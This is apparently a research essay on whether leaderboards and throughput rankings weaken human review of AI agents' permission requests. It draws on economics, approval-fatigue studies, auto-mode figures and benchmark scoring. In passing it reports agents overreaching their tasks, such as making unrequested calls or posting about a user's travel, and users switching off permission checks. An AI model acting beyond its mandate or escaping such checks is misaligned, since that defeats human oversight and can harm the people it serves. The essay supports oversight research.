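Greater tolerance or misplaced confidence explains this better than reduced attention does. It is hard to tell which of the two was at work, because the officers may not have believed their own ratings. Cole and colleagues suggest that some may have feared for their reputation if they approved a loan they had rated poorly, while others may have persuaded themselves that the loans were sound. An experiment with supervisors of AI agents could reduce this problem by paying them for accurate risk estimates.

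Under a pure volume bonus, an officer who cared only about pay would have approved every loan. Most officers did not, so they presumably had some other reason to avoid bad loans, such as professional pride or concern about their careers. In the model's terms, s was above zero even where there was no penalty.

In *Loan prospecting and the loss of soft information*, Agarwal and Ben-David (2018) studied a bank that paid loan officers by volume. New loans rose by 31% and the default rate by 24%. If that rate is per loan, the number of defaults rose by about 62%, twice the rise in lending. But the bank was also paying its officers to find new borrowers, so their approval decisions may not explain all of the rise in defaults. The approved loans looked no riskier on paper, and the officers relied more on hard information, meaning facts that fit on a form. A similar change among supervisors of AI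 agents might not show up in the approval logs.

Both studies concern bonuses, so neither shows that r is above zero for a bare ranking.

### Holmström and Milgrom's multitask result

The fall in attention is an example of a more general result in economics. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered workers who divide their effort between a task their employer can measure and one it can't. Their main example was a plan to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Similarly, a supervisor could neglect careful review if the employer counts approvals but doesn't measure how carefully the supervisor makes them.

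If the measure is perfectly accurate, the best reward for one more unit of measured work is

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ is the value to the employer of a unit of measured work, and B₂ is the value of a unit of unmeasured work. The fraction C₁₂ / C₂₂ comes from the worker's costs and equals the amount of unmeasured work the worker drops to produce one more unit of measured work. Suppose an extra approval is worth 4, a unit of scrutiny is worth 6, and each extra approval reduces scrutiny by half a unit. The best reward is then 4 − (6 × ½), or 1. If a unit of scrutiny is worth 10 instead, the best reward is −1, and the employer should discourage speed even though speed is useful.

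Rewarding the measured task does this damage only if the two tasks are substitutes, meaning that more effort on one makes effort on the other harder. When they are complements, C₁₂ is negative and the case for a reward is stronger. A supervisor who studies how an agent works may become both quicker at approving safe actions and better at spotting dangerous ones, so a ranking that encouraged such study could improve both. A ranking is more likely to do harm at the end of a long queue, when the supervisor can go faster only by reading less.

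Holmstrom and Milgrom also showed that an employer should pay a fixed wage with no bonus if the unmeasured task is essential, draws on the same attention as the measured one, and gets some effort from workers without extra pay. The last condition matters because if supervisors check only when rewarded, removing the ranking will not make them start. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) cites a model by Athey and colleagues in which giving formal authority to an AI system reduces workers' incentive to look for useful information. Supervisors could therefore be inattentive before any ranking is introduced.

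Holmstrom and Milgrom would give the easily measured tasks to one person and the rest to another where an employer can split the job. For AI agents, this argues against having a ranked operator also supervise the agent they operate. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies the theory to AI systems, so measuring volume could distort the agent's work as well as its supervisor's.

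### When a ranking has no effect or makes supervisors more careful

A ranking can count harms as well as finished tasks. If each harm lowers the supervisor's rank by an amount worth k to them, the threshold becomes (b + r) / (sL + k). In the worked example, k must exceed 500 before the supervisor goes back to refusing the 2% requests. One finished task is worth 20 in rank, so a harm must count for more than 25 tasks. If it counts for 100, the threshold returns to 1%, and a larger penalty makes the supervisor more cautious than they would be without a ranking. These figures assume that the organisation discovers every harm. If it discovers only half, the penalties must be twice as large to have the same effect.

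Cole and colleagues found that penalties for bad outcomes can improve loan officers' decisions. When they raised the reward for good loans and charged officers for defaults, approvals of bad loans fell by 11 percentage points, while total lending fell only slightly.

A large s can also make a ranking harmless. If the supervisor expects to bear half of the loss, the ranking raises the threshold from 0.2% to 0.6%, but none of the 1,000 requests falls between those figures, so the supervisor approves the same 900. A supervisor who expects to bear almost none of the loss may already approve everything, in which case the ranking changes no decisions. The ranking is most dangerous for values of s between these two, where many requests are just risky enough that the supervisor would have refused them before.

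The evidence that s affects decisions is weaker than one might expect from the formula. Cole and colleagues gave some loan officers 200 rupees that they could lose through bad decisions. The officers' behaviour changed only modestly, and the differences were not statistically significant. But losing a small sum in an experiment is much less serious than losing a job, so personal responsibility may matter more at work.

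Quick discovery of harm should help too, mainly because a company can trace a fresh mistake to the person who approved it and supervisors learn sooner that their estimates were wrong. Letting the company take back the credit for a bad approval has less effect. If harm cancels both b and r, the ranked supervisor's threshold falls only from 3% to 2.9%, because a 2% risk of losing 30 is trivial. Delay also weakens incentives that encourage care. When loan officers had to pay to read parts of a file, those facing immediate rewards and penalties bought about 1.2 more sections than officers on the baseline scheme. When the same payments were postponed by 90 days, officers bought about half a section fewer than the baseline.

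## Experiments on rank and the willingness to take risks

Economists' studies of investors, fund managers and salespeople provide some evidence on whether people will take more risk just to rank higher, which studies of bonuses cannot show. None of these people supervised AI agents, so applying the results to people who do takes some inference.

### Rankings with no money attached

Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk‐Taking in the Finance Industry*, ran experiments with 657 finance professionals and 432 students. They tested rankings that had no effect on pay and, separately, tournament pay, which depends on a person's final rank. Both made professionals who were behind take more risk. Students responded only to tournament pay. The unpaid rankings were also anonymous, according to *Social motives and risk taking in investment decisions*, so professionals cared about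 their rank even though colleagues could not tell whose it was.

In an online version of the task, the computer put each professional in a group of six and set the members' starting ranks by randomly assigning them amounts from $31.50 to $54, spaced $4.50 apart. Each person then chose between a safe $2.25 and a gamble with a 75% chance of winning $9 and a 25% chance of losing $18. The gamble is also worth $2.25 on average (0.75 × 9 − 0.25 × 18). The safe payment was too small to close the gap to the next person. Winning the gamble was worth two places and losing it meant dropping four, though someone in last place could not drop any further.

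*Delegated investment decisions and rankings* (Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel, 2020) used this task with 805 American professionals, most of whom invested for real clients. The 32 clients provided more than $25,000 of their own money and agreed in writing to bear any losses. The table shows the share of choices in which professionals took the gamble, calculated from the published regression results.

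| Who bore the result, and how the professional earned money | Top half of the ranking | Bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| The professional alone | 50% | 62% |
| A client, with the professional earning the same amount | 50% | 60% |
| The same, with a reminder about the client beside each decision | 56% | 64% |
| A client, with the same reminder but a fixed $45 for the professional | 61% | 60% |

When they invested for themselves, professionals in the bottom half gambled about a quarter more often than those in the top half. The sample in this row is the 2018 sample plus 51 people, so the result is not a fully independent replication. The table shows that position matters, but because everyone saw a ranking, it doesn't show how much risk the professionals would have taken without one.

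For supervisors of AI agents, the second and third rows are the most worrying. The professionals knew that a real person would bear the losses, but those who were behind still took more risk. The gap between the two halves was slightly smaller than when they invested for themselves, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The professionals' own appetite for risk affected their choices, while their beliefs about the client's appetite had no detectable effect. If supervisors behave in the same way, a company's stated tolerance for risk may influence approvals less than managers expect.

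Most supervisors probably earn a salary, so the last row is closest to their situation. The gap between the two halves disappeared there because those at the top gambled about as often as everyone else, not because those at the bottom became more careful. This resembles the case in the approval model in which a supervisor bears almost none of the loss, so a ranking has few decisions left to change. Kirchler and colleagues call the evidence on fixed pay tentative because the rank effect did not differ significantly from the one in the row above.

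Starting money may explain part of the pattern, because the professional in last place also started with the least. Kirchler and colleagues argue that this should work against their finding, since people with less money usually take less risk. But Krull, Pelster and Steinorth (2024) found the reverse. People in last place took 17.6 percentage points more risk than people in first when effort or skill determined rank, and 11.3 points more when luck did. When they separated rank from starting money in a further test, the money explained most of the difference. The fixed-pay result is consistent with this, because those professionals still saw their rank but their earnings no longer varied with it. However, the 2018 study found that displaying an unpaid ranking triggered the extra risk-taking among those behind. Rank alone probably affects some people's choices, but perhaps by less than the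 raw gap suggests.

The professionals may also be unusually competitive. Kirchler and colleagues asked people how important it was to be the best at what they do, on a scale from 1 to 7. Finance professionals averaged 5.63, compared with 4.58 for the general population and 6.12 for professional athletes. The students were indifferent to unpaid rankings, which is another reason not to assume that a software engineer or a refund clerk would react as a fund manager does.

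### Cheating and sabotage for status

The evidence is clearer that some people will give something up for rank alone. In *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2014) paid participants a flat wage, so ranking higher earned them no extra money. Telling people how they compared with others increased average effort, but it also led some to spend their own money to sabotage other people's work or inflate their own results. In the approval model, r was above zero for these participants even without a bonus.

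The inflated results resemble the padded token counts at Microsoft and Amazon, but inflating a count is different from accepting a risk to somebody else. The participants who cheated knew they were cheating, whereas a supervisor who approves a doubtful action can hope it will do no harm. That hope might make a risky approval easier to justify than cheating, but the experiment did not test this.

Ranking engineers on a leaderboard could also lead to sabotage. If they review each other's changes, a reviewer can hold a rival back by delaying approval or demanding unnecessary revisions. The same engineer could then be too lenient with their own agent and too strict with a colleague's.

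### Fund managers who trail at mid-year

Investment funds compete in annual rankings. Investors put a lot of money into the best performers but withdraw little from the worst, and funds typically charge a percentage of the money they manage. Individual managers often face similar incentives. *Compensation Structures in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Brown and Starks, strategy+business) describes a bonus of 100% of salary for finishing in the top quarter, 50% for the next quarter and nothing for the bottom half. A manager already heading for the bottom half loses no bonus by falling further.

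A fund manager who is behind a rival can have a better chance of catching up by taking more risk. Suppose the fund is 2 percentage points behind, the rival's return for the year is already settled, and the fund's remaining return is normally distributed around zero. Raising the standard deviation of that return from 1 point to 4 increases the fund's chance of overtaking from about 2% to 31%. The average return stays the same, but investors face much larger possible losses.

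Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, looked for this behaviour in 334 American growth funds. Each year they split the funds at the mid-year median, then compared how much each fund's volatility changed afterwards. Funds below the median tended to raise their volatility more than those above it. If position made no difference, half of the trailing funds would show an above-median change in risk. Goriaev, Nijman and Werker (2001), in *On the Empirical Evidence of Mutual Fund Strategic Risk Taking*, report figures from the study that imply a share of about 45% in 1980–82 and 62% in 1989–91. *Of Tournaments and Temptations* links the rise to the financial press's growing attention to relative performance. If this is right, a ranking encourages more risk-taking when more people are watching it.

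Later researchers questioned whether the effect was real. Busse used daily returns instead of monthly ones and found no such pattern. Goriaev and colleagues pointed out that funds' returns often move together, so several hundred funds provide far fewer than several hundred independent observations. When they corrected for this in the same kind of comparison, they found a statistically significant result in only one of 19 years, about what chance would produce.

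Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, identified another problem, which is that sorting funds by their returns in the first half of the year also partly sorts them by risk. In a rising market, for example, many of the funds at the bottom will have taken unusually little risk, and their risk is likely to return to normal whether or not their managers are trying to catch up. After correcting for this bias, Schwarz still found that trailing managers increased their risk.

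Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, offer a different explanation for the gap between leaders and laggards. In their model, several funds compete for a single prize and all start by taking as much risk as they can. Near the end, a leader with a large enough lead reduces risk to protect it, while the others keep taking as much risk as they can. Daily data from 1999 to 2022 supported the prediction about leaders. Funds in the leading group cut their annualised volatility by 0.42 percentage points relative to those in the middle, and the funds with the largest leads cut it most.

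The trailing funds also cut their volatility, by 0.34 points, which the model does not predict. Chen and colleagues suggest that the managers of these funds feared dismissal. The 1996 result, which seemed to show trailing funds taking more risk, may therefore reflect leading funds taking less. Evidence that trailing people take more risk is considerably weaker in the field than in experiments, and a manager who could be dismissed over one bad result has a reason to take less risk.

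### Rankings that discourage people

Rankings can also reduce effort. In *Rank Incentives*, Iwan Barankay describes a randomised experiment with furniture salespeople who all knew their rank beforehand. When the company stopped telling some of them their rank, their sales rose by 11%, which was only a tenth of a standard deviation because sales varied so widely. The whole increase came from men, whereas Kirchler and colleagues found no difference between men and women in how rank affected risk-taking.

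The salespeople handled several brands, and when their rank was worse than they expected, they moved their effort to other brands. Removing the ranking had a larger effect where they had more scope to do this. Barankay also tried adding benchmarks to the rank, which improved sales compared with rank alone, but not significantly compared with giving no feedback.

Barankay, in *Rankings and Social Tournaments*, found similar discouragement among crowd-sourcing workers, who do small tasks online. Rank did not affect their current or future pay. Workers who learned their rank were less likely to return for more work than those who did not, and those who returned were less productive. Charness and colleagues, by contrast, observed increased effort, so a ranking does not reliably make people work harder.

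Barankay measured output, not risk, so the consequences for approvals are uncertain. A supervisor who gives up on the leaderboard no longer gains from approving doubtful requests, and might spend more time on unmeasured parts of the job, including careful review. But a discouraged supervisor might equally stop caring about the work and check less. The salespeople put their effort into other products, but a supervisor may have no such alternative that the company values.

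### Surgeon report cards

The rankings discussed so far reward good results, but some rankings compare bad ones. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing hospitals' and surgeons' death rates for heart bypass surgery. In *Is More Information Better?* (2003), Dranove, Kessler and colleagues compared older heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere, before and after the change. They found that providers shifted surgery towards healthier patients. The report cards also helped to match patients with suitable hospitals, but overall they increased the use of medical resources and worsened health outcomes, especially for sicker patients.

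The report cards adjusted for how ill patients were, but a surgeon can see signs of danger that the adjustment misses. Surgeons can protect their figures by turning away a patient who looks riskier than the records suggest. If that patient then dies without an operation, the death does not count against the surgeon.

A supervisor of AI agents could be in the same position if a dashboard counted harmful approvals but ignored harmful refusals. In the hypothetical figures used earlier for the approval model, a finished task was worth 30 to the ranked supervisor, who expected to bear 1,000 of the loss from a harm. If each harm also led to a loss of rank worth 40,000 to the supervisor, the approval threshold would fall to 30 / 41,000, or about 0.07%, and the supervisor would refuse even the 900 requests with a 0.1% chance of harm. If each finished task is worth 100 to the organisation and each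 harm loses it 10,000, those refusals would lose it 81,000 in expected value.

Penalising bad outcomes works better when people cannot improve their figures by avoiding difficult cases. Doctors, for instance, have written fewer unnecessary antibiotic prescriptions when they were compared with their peers. In the refund shop, the manager could count both the valid claims a supervisor rejected and the wrongful refunds the supervisor approved. The manager would also need to assign requests at random, or supervisors could protect their records by leaving the hard ones to someone else.

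### Choosing a gamble and approving an agent's action

In the investment experiments, a bad outcome could lower a person's rank, but it usually does not on a leaderboard of tickets closed per hour, because a wrongful refund still counts as a closed ticket. A leading fund manager can protect their rank by taking less risk, while a leading supervisor protects theirs by continuing to approve quickly. Supervisors at the top of such a leaderboard may therefore not show the caution that Chen and colleagues found among leading funds.

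The gamble in the investment task could lift someone two places at once, but a supervisor who is far behind cannot catch up with one approval, which adds only one ticket. They could catch up by switching off permission requests for an afternoon. This is closer to the gamble because it trades many small delays for a chance of serious harm. Studies that measure only individual approvals would not detect this behavior.

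The professionals in Kirchler and colleagues' experiment knew that the gamble failed one time in four. They did not have to inspect anything or guess the odds, so the experiment is a good test of whether ranking makes people more tolerant of risk. Supervisors of AI agents rarely know the odds of failure. A ranking could also make them less attentive or more confident, so its total effect on false approvals could be larger than its effect through risk tolerance alone.

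Supervisors also differ from investors in that they allow risks an agent has proposed rather than choosing their own. They may feel less responsible for an action they did not think of, though they may also worry more about harming a customer than about losing their own money. According to Kirchler and colleagues, participants in some experiments took more risk for others than for themselves, while in other experiments they took less. The loan officers studied by Cole and colleagues judged other people's proposals, and participants in the experiments by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues judged AI agents' actions, but none of them could move up a ranking.

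The experiment proposed earlier could also randomly assign supervisors' starting places on the leaderboard. Harmful approvals would lower the rank of only half the supervisors. If leaders approved more risky requests only when harm left their rank unchanged, the organisation could address the problem by changing what the leaderboard counts. If supervisors at the bottom approved more risky requests in both groups, the organisation would have reason to stop showing them their rank.

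## Reviewing agents' actions when requests are many and time is short

In the approval model, a ranking discourages checking because the supervisor could use the same minutes to approve another request. This matters more when there is little time for each request. A supervisor with six hours for review has 180 seconds for each of 120 requests, but only 30 seconds for each of 720 and 10 seconds for each of 2,160.

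A sensible supervisor would spend more time on the requests that look serious. Suppose 5% of requests get three minutes each. That leaves about 22 seconds for each of the others on a day with 720 requests, and about one second on a day with 2,160. Selective review can therefore cope with 720 requests a day but not with 2,160, and it always depends on picking the right 5% at a glance.

### How long AI agents wait for people

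Some agents already produce more than their supervisors can read. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, the agents that the company's employees ran interactively were working six hours for every hour the employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists this kind of saturation among the ways that systems of agents can fail.

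Accounts of the Anthropic study differ on how long agents wait for people. According to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary on a Korean software forum, agents spent about 80% of the time in interactive sessions waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, makes the weaker claim that 80% of session delays came from waiting for people. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, writes that agents spend more time waiting than working, which fits the first account better.

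If the first version is right, in a 100-minute session the agent works for 20 minutes and spends 80 waiting for a person to respond. Doubling the agent's speed would shorten the session to 90 minutes, while doubling the person's would shorten it to 60. An operator ranked on tasks per hour would gain far more by replying sooner than by finding a faster agent.

Supervisors can reply sooner without reviewing less. An agent that has finished its task while its user is at lunch is also waiting for input, and shortening that wait doesn't make the work less safe. Hochstein points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. But a ranking by output would penalise every minute an agent is idle, even if the supervisor spent that minute reviewing.

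Some of Anthropic's results are reassuring. According to the Korean summary, code changes per engineer rose to 5.1 times their December 2025 level, yet engineers deleted or reversed agent-written code no more often than code written by people. Reversals might have been more common if reviewers had started approving everything, although they reflect only the problems that someone later noticed. Employees also spent 22% of their time managing agents, up from 10%, and some of that work went into tools for monitoring the agents.

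### What software workers say about approving requests

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 people who use AI agents in software work and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% that they skim them, and 20.6% that they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time.

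Many reviewers look more closely at some requests than at others: 76.6% do so for requests to write or delete files or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% do so for unexpected requests. This is reasonable when the queue is long, but reviewers who rely on it would miss the file in Hossain and colleagues' example, which looked ordinary but contained forbidden data.

Two of the interviewees said they reviewed agents' actions less carefully when time was short. One said of having a delivery due in three hours, "I'm not going to read anything", and would test the result afterwards and ship it if it worked. The other often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something". A student interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* also reported being "more mindless" when rushing.

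Both software workers had used AI assistants for less than six months, so years of clicking through prompts cannot explain their behavior. Approval fatigue, the decline in attention that follows many similar requests for permission, develops gradually, but a deadline can stop someone from reading requests on the first day. A throughput ranking creates time pressure as a deadline does, but the pressure continues after the work is delivered.

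These are people's own accounts of their behaviour, and Salerno and colleagues think the share who admit to becoming less careful is probably an underestimate. The researchers also recruited partly through their own contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions.

### Where the 93% approval figure comes from

Salerno and colleagues compare this loss of care to reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. The figure comes from Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode, in which a second AI system checks actions in place of the user. Anthropic gives the figure when describing approval fatigue, but does not break it down by user, session length or type of request, or estimate how many of the requests a careful person would have refused.

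Without an estimate of how many requests are bad, neither the 93% approval rate nor the later rate of 97% can show that reviewers were careless. Suppose 70 of 1,000 requests are bad. A perfect reviewer refuses those 70 and approves 93%. A reviewer who refuses 70 at random also approves 93%, but stops only about five of the bad ones.

Anthropic's test with a planted dangerous command avoids this problem. The paid testers caught the command 13.6% of the time overall, but according to Anthropic the rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Of these studies, this one shows the clearest sign of approval fatigue and comes closest to testing how the number of requests affects reviewers.

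Even so, fatigue accounts for little of the overall failure. If the testers had stayed as alert as they were at the start, they would still have missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, compared with the 86% they actually missed. One likely reason they missed so many even at the start is that they had nothing at stake, which in the approval model means their share of any loss was close to zero.

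Fatigue may not explain the whole decline. Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous command appeared at a randomly chosen point. If it did not, the people who had answered 50 prompts before seeing it may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

### Fewer requests did not lead to stricter review

If overload were the main problem, people with fewer requests to review should catch more of the bad ones. Yan's simulated day allows a rough check because people received different numbers of requests under its three arrangements. The table gives averages per person, with time per request calculated from the published totals.

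| Arrangement | Requests reviewed | Seconds per request | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approves each action | 18 | 7.9 | 59.6% |
| A model reviews first and refers some actions to the person | 10 | 12.0 | 53.9% |
| The person sets standing rules | 10.9 | 9.0 | 39.6% |

The people with the most requests and the least time for each blocked the most overreach. This does not show that haste helps, because the model referred all seven overreaching actions along with only three legitimate ones, so the people who received its referrals had harder decisions to make. Yan also recruited extra participants for the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment, although the result was similar without them. The 18 requests, handled in under two and a half minutes, were probably too few to tire anyone. Still, the comparison suggests that reducing the number of requests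 will not by itself make people stricter.

Participants also distinguished between actions rather than approving everything by reflex. Among those who reviewed every action, 88% allowed the agent to make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed it to post publicly that the user was travelling. They seem to have judged some of the overreach useful, which looks more like tolerance than inattention. A shorter queue would not change that.

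Participants' decisions during the simulated day did not always match what they had wanted beforehand. Those in the standing-rules group reviewed 56 overreaching actions of a kind they had earlier said the agent should never take, and they approved 24 of them. Yan did not ask them why, but a request may seem more reasonable in the middle of a task than it did in the abstract, or people may find it easier to say yes.

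The participants who approved each action handled 18 requests at about eight seconds each. At that pace, they would handle more than 2,700 in six hours. They might not still be blocking 60% of the overreach by then, given what happened to Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts.

### Checks that miss the defect

The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had minutes rather than seconds for each piece of work. For each task, they asked a coding agent to write a short program, which had to pass automatic checks before they could hand it in. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality, and programs with a silent defect passed them. Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects, and the share resolved ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

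Few of the 43 failures came from not checking at all.

| Where the review went wrong | Failures |
|---|---|
| No checks beyond the automatic ones | 6 |
| Only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Looked for a plausible problem, but not the one that was there | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

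In one task, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its work could easily miss this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should be zero. More time would have helped the 23 people in the second row only if they had used it for a different kind of check.

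Participants had little idea when they were failing. In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the program met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, their average confidence was 4.30 when they had resolved the defect and 4.12 when they had not. Seeing their results from that round did not make their confidence noticeably more accurate in the next. Yan's participants likewise reported feeling very much in control under all three arrangements, including the one in which the most overreach got through. A manager therefore cannot find out whether a ranking has weakened review by asking supervisors how well they are doing.

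The time participants took was more informative. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of the difference was probably time spent repairing the defects they found, so working more slowly did not necessarily cause the better results. Still, a throughput ranking would reward the pace associated with missed defects. In six hours, someone working at that pace would finish about 62 tasks, compared with about 33 at the slower pace.

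Measuring how busy supervisors look could also mislead a manager. Participants who resolved a silent defect spent 62% of their time without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. They probably spent some of that time reading or thinking. A dashboard that counted time without typing as idle would make the more effective reviewers look less productive.

A visible failure seemed to make participants more careful, but only briefly. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a task on which the automatic checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when one sound piece of work came in between. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, it is a concern for supervisors of reliable agents, who may see hundreds of sound requests between failures.

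### Deference and loss of skill

People may also defer to an agent even when they have the expertise to disagree. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. In 86% of cases, they chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. The choices in such an analysis often have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not necessarily a mistake. But because the agent's preference was random, a rate that high is hard to explain unless the agent strongly influenced the analysts.

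Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of automation makes deference worse, because people lose the skills they need to notice when something is wrong. They trace this to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation. They also argue that people do not easily switch from quick, habitual judgment to careful analysis mid-task. If they are right, a supervisor who speeds up to climb a ranking may find it hard to slow down for the one request that needs attention. Theirs is a position paper, and they did not test this on people who are ranked.

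### Experienced users who approve less and interrupt more

Experienced Claude Code users skip approvals more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt more often, which Anthropic interprets as a change of strategy. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, accepts that interpretation and calls the change deliberate rather than reckless.

Watching an agent's progress and interrupting when it goes wrong can be a good use of limited attention, because the supervisor does not have to answer dozens of routine requests. This works only if the supervisor is watching and can react before the harm happens. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, the median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds, but stretches at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in October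 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. Few people will watch one agent closely for that long while supervising others.

The usage data also cannot show that experience caused the change, because people who reach 750 sessions are heavy users who may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start. The researchers did not count how many harmful actions each group let through. In Anthropic's data, even experienced users interrupted fewer than one turn in ten.

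Some users switch off requests altogether. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users had at some point either used that mode or told the software to stop asking about terminal commands. It also reports that permission fatigue had been pushing engineers at Gusto, a customer that now uses auto mode, towards bypassing the checks entirely. Switching off requests, an easy way to raise a throughput count, was therefore already common, though this evidence doesn't show that the users were competing with anyone.

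### What a ranking might add to a busy queue

Salerno and colleagues, Yan and *Looks Fine to Me* provide good evidence that people miss a great deal when they review agents' work. Their evidence that long queues and deadlines make this worse is weaker, because they did not give some participants a tighter deadline or a higher quota than others. They also did not show anyone a ranking, so they leave open whether one would add to the problem.

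The experiment proposed earlier could answer this if it also randomly varied the number of requests and the time allowed. The ranking's effect on attention might be greatest at a moderate volume. With 120 requests in six hours, a supervisor can review carefully and still finish. With 2,160, the supervisor has so little time to check each request that a ranking can hardly reduce it further. At volumes between these, the supervisor can choose how carefully to look.

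A ranking that led operators to stop reviewing actions themselves could reduce harm or increase it, depending on what replaced their review. Anthropic's auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in a test where people caught 13.6%. At those rates, about 864 of 1,000 such commands would get past the human testers and 110 would get past auto mode, while all 1,000 would run if the operator had switched off every check.

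Moving to auto mode may also raise a team's count. Among business customers who adopted it, users of auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. In real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, Anthropic found serious unrequested harm in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users generally chose their own mode, though, and some may have kept manual approval for riskier work. Anthropic has an interest in promoting its product, but it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. An operator who hands over that review to move up the ranking is going against the seller's own advice.

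## Benchmark scores in procurement and the trust they create

A company often sees an agent's benchmark score before anyone there has used it. The score can create the misplaced confidence described in the approval model, but only if it overstates the agent's safety and the agent's supervisors know the score and believe it. Most of the evidence concerns the scores rather than their effect on supervisors.

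### How τ-bench scores an agent

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking each attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a widely used one for agents that deal with customers, with 115 tasks set in an online shop and 50 at an airline. In each task, a language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see. The agent must help the customer while obeying a written policy, and can look up and change records in an invented database.

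In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one of these is possible, the customer wants whichever saves more money, and wants to know both amounts. To succeed, the agent must return the bottle, make no other change to the database, and mention both $54.04 and $41.64. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the one correct final state and searches the agent's messages for the two figures. The attempt scores 1 if everything matches and 0 otherwise. The agent's average score across all tasks decides its place on a leaderboard.

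This kind of marking is quick, does not depend on anyone's opinion, and catches many broken rules. For example, if an agent changes a ticket that the airline's policy does not allow it to change, the database ends up in the wrong state. But Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could process a return without first getting the explicit customer confirmation that the policy requires and still score 1.

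### A leaderboard based on office work

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built the *EnterpriseClawBench* leaderboard from requests that employees of an AI start-up had made to the company's agent between March and May 2026. They turned these requests into 852 tasks, many of which require a file such as a spreadsheet or a presentation. The main ranking uses 120 of the tasks, which people had checked. Software first tests whether the agent delivered the right type of file and whether it opens. A language model then grades the contents on qualities such as accuracy and usefulness.

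The table ranks 32 combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. The best combination scored 0.663 out of 1.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 0.62 and 0.64 in three harnesses but only 0.458 in another, Hermes. Zhong and colleagues attribute the drop partly to approval checks. Hermes more often blocked the model's attempts to run scripts and explore its surroundings, and some sessions ended without a finished file. They do not report whether the blocked actions were dangerous. Even so, a buyer choosing a harness for this model by score alone would reject the one that blocked more actions.

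The grades were also less dependable for visual work than for text. For 24 text outputs, the language model and human graders ranked the work in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.79. For 24 visual outputs, the correlation was −0.26, so the model tended to grade work higher when people rated it lower. Outsiders cannot rerun the test because the tasks contain the company's private data.

### The chance of succeeding every time

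A customer-service agent handles similar requests repeatedly, so its score on single attempts can make it look more dependable than it is. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed. An agent with a 90% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9⁸).

To estimate pass^k, testers run each task n times and count the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

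C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, so the formula gives the share of those choices in which every run succeeded. For an agent that succeeds in six of eight runs, the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. The testers then average the estimates across tasks.

Two agents that both score 90% on single attempts can have very different pass^8 scores. An agent that fails at random on a tenth of its attempts at every task has a pass^8 of 43%, while one that always completes the same nine tasks in ten and always fails the rest has a pass^8 of 90%. The second agent is much easier to supervise, because the supervisor can learn which requests it gets wrong and give those to a person.

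Real agents are usually somewhere in between. Sierra, which developed τ-bench and sells customer-service agents, later added a set of banking tasks. In *τ-knowledge*, GPT-5.5 completed 37.4% of these tasks on a single attempt and 20.6% on all four of four attempts. If its chance of success had been 37.4% on every task, it would have completed only about 2% of them all four times. It must therefore have been fairly dependable on some tasks and nearly always failed others.

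### How chance and errors affect rank

Suppose ten agents are equally good, with a 90% chance of success on every task, and a benchmark tests each of them once on 100 tasks. The standard deviation of each score is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 percentage points. On average, the highest of the ten scores will be about 94% and the lowest about 85%. The leaderboard will show a gap of about nine points between first and last even though the agents are equally good.

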